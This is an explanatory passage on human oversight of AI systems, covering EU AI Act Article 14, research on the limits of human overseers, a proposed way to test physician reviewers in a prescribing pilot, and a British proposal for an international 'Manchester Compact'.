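The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Its closest requirement is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

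Nolla's first stage would fit these duties well because it has two physicians who can reject any prescription. Its third stage would fit less well, because nobody looks at most cases and a reviewer can't reverse a treatment that a patient has already used. Whether this lighter oversight is proportionate for acne cream is a matter of judgment, and Article 14 doesn't specify a number of cases after which supervision may loosen.

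These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use a planning agent like the Pentagon's Agent Network without meeting any of Article 14's requirements, which will all apply to a company that uses software to sort job applications. The exclusion covers uses where a mistake can kill people, although armed forces must still follow the laws of war and their own national rules.

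### When can a person meet these duties?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, enough self-control to act on that understanding, and suitable intentions. Article 14 deals most with power and understanding. It has less on self-control, which includes staying attentive, even though Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands when they could have refused them. It also can't do much about intentions. For example, a reviewer may have a motive to approve if their employer loses money with every rejection.

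Ben Green is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that oversight rules can make things worse by encouraging officials to adopt faulty software, since a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. Before an institution uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show that the proposed oversight works.

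That seems right, and it is practical. A regulator could slip 20 deliberately wrong prescriptions into the first 100 that Nolla's physicians review, and remove them before they reached a patient. If the physicians caught 19, their approval would be good evidence that a prescription was sound, but if they caught only five, the first stage would offer much less protection than it appears to. Telling the physicians about automation bias might satisfy the wording of Article 14, but it would not show how many errors they catch.

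A person also has to be good at the task. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people then overrode good advice.

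This supports loosening supervision as a system improves. But the experiments measured average performance, and a person who makes the average slightly worse may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster. Stanislav Petrov, for example, would have added nothing on days when the Soviet warning system worked properly. One way to get both benefits is to leave routine cases to the AI and give people the unusual ones, with enough time and an independent source of information. HERA's procedure works roughly this way, but it relies on the agent to notice unusual cases.

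### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

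So far it is only a proposal. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September. British companies may therefore wait some time for binding rules.

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and it works by consensus. The talks on autonomous weapons showed how easily consensus can weaken a text. Governments could easily sign a promise of human oversight, because each could take it to mean either Nolla's first stage or its third. A promise to disclose incidents would be easier to check and more useful. If countries shared their reports, regulators could look for rare failures across far more cases than any single pilot program will have.
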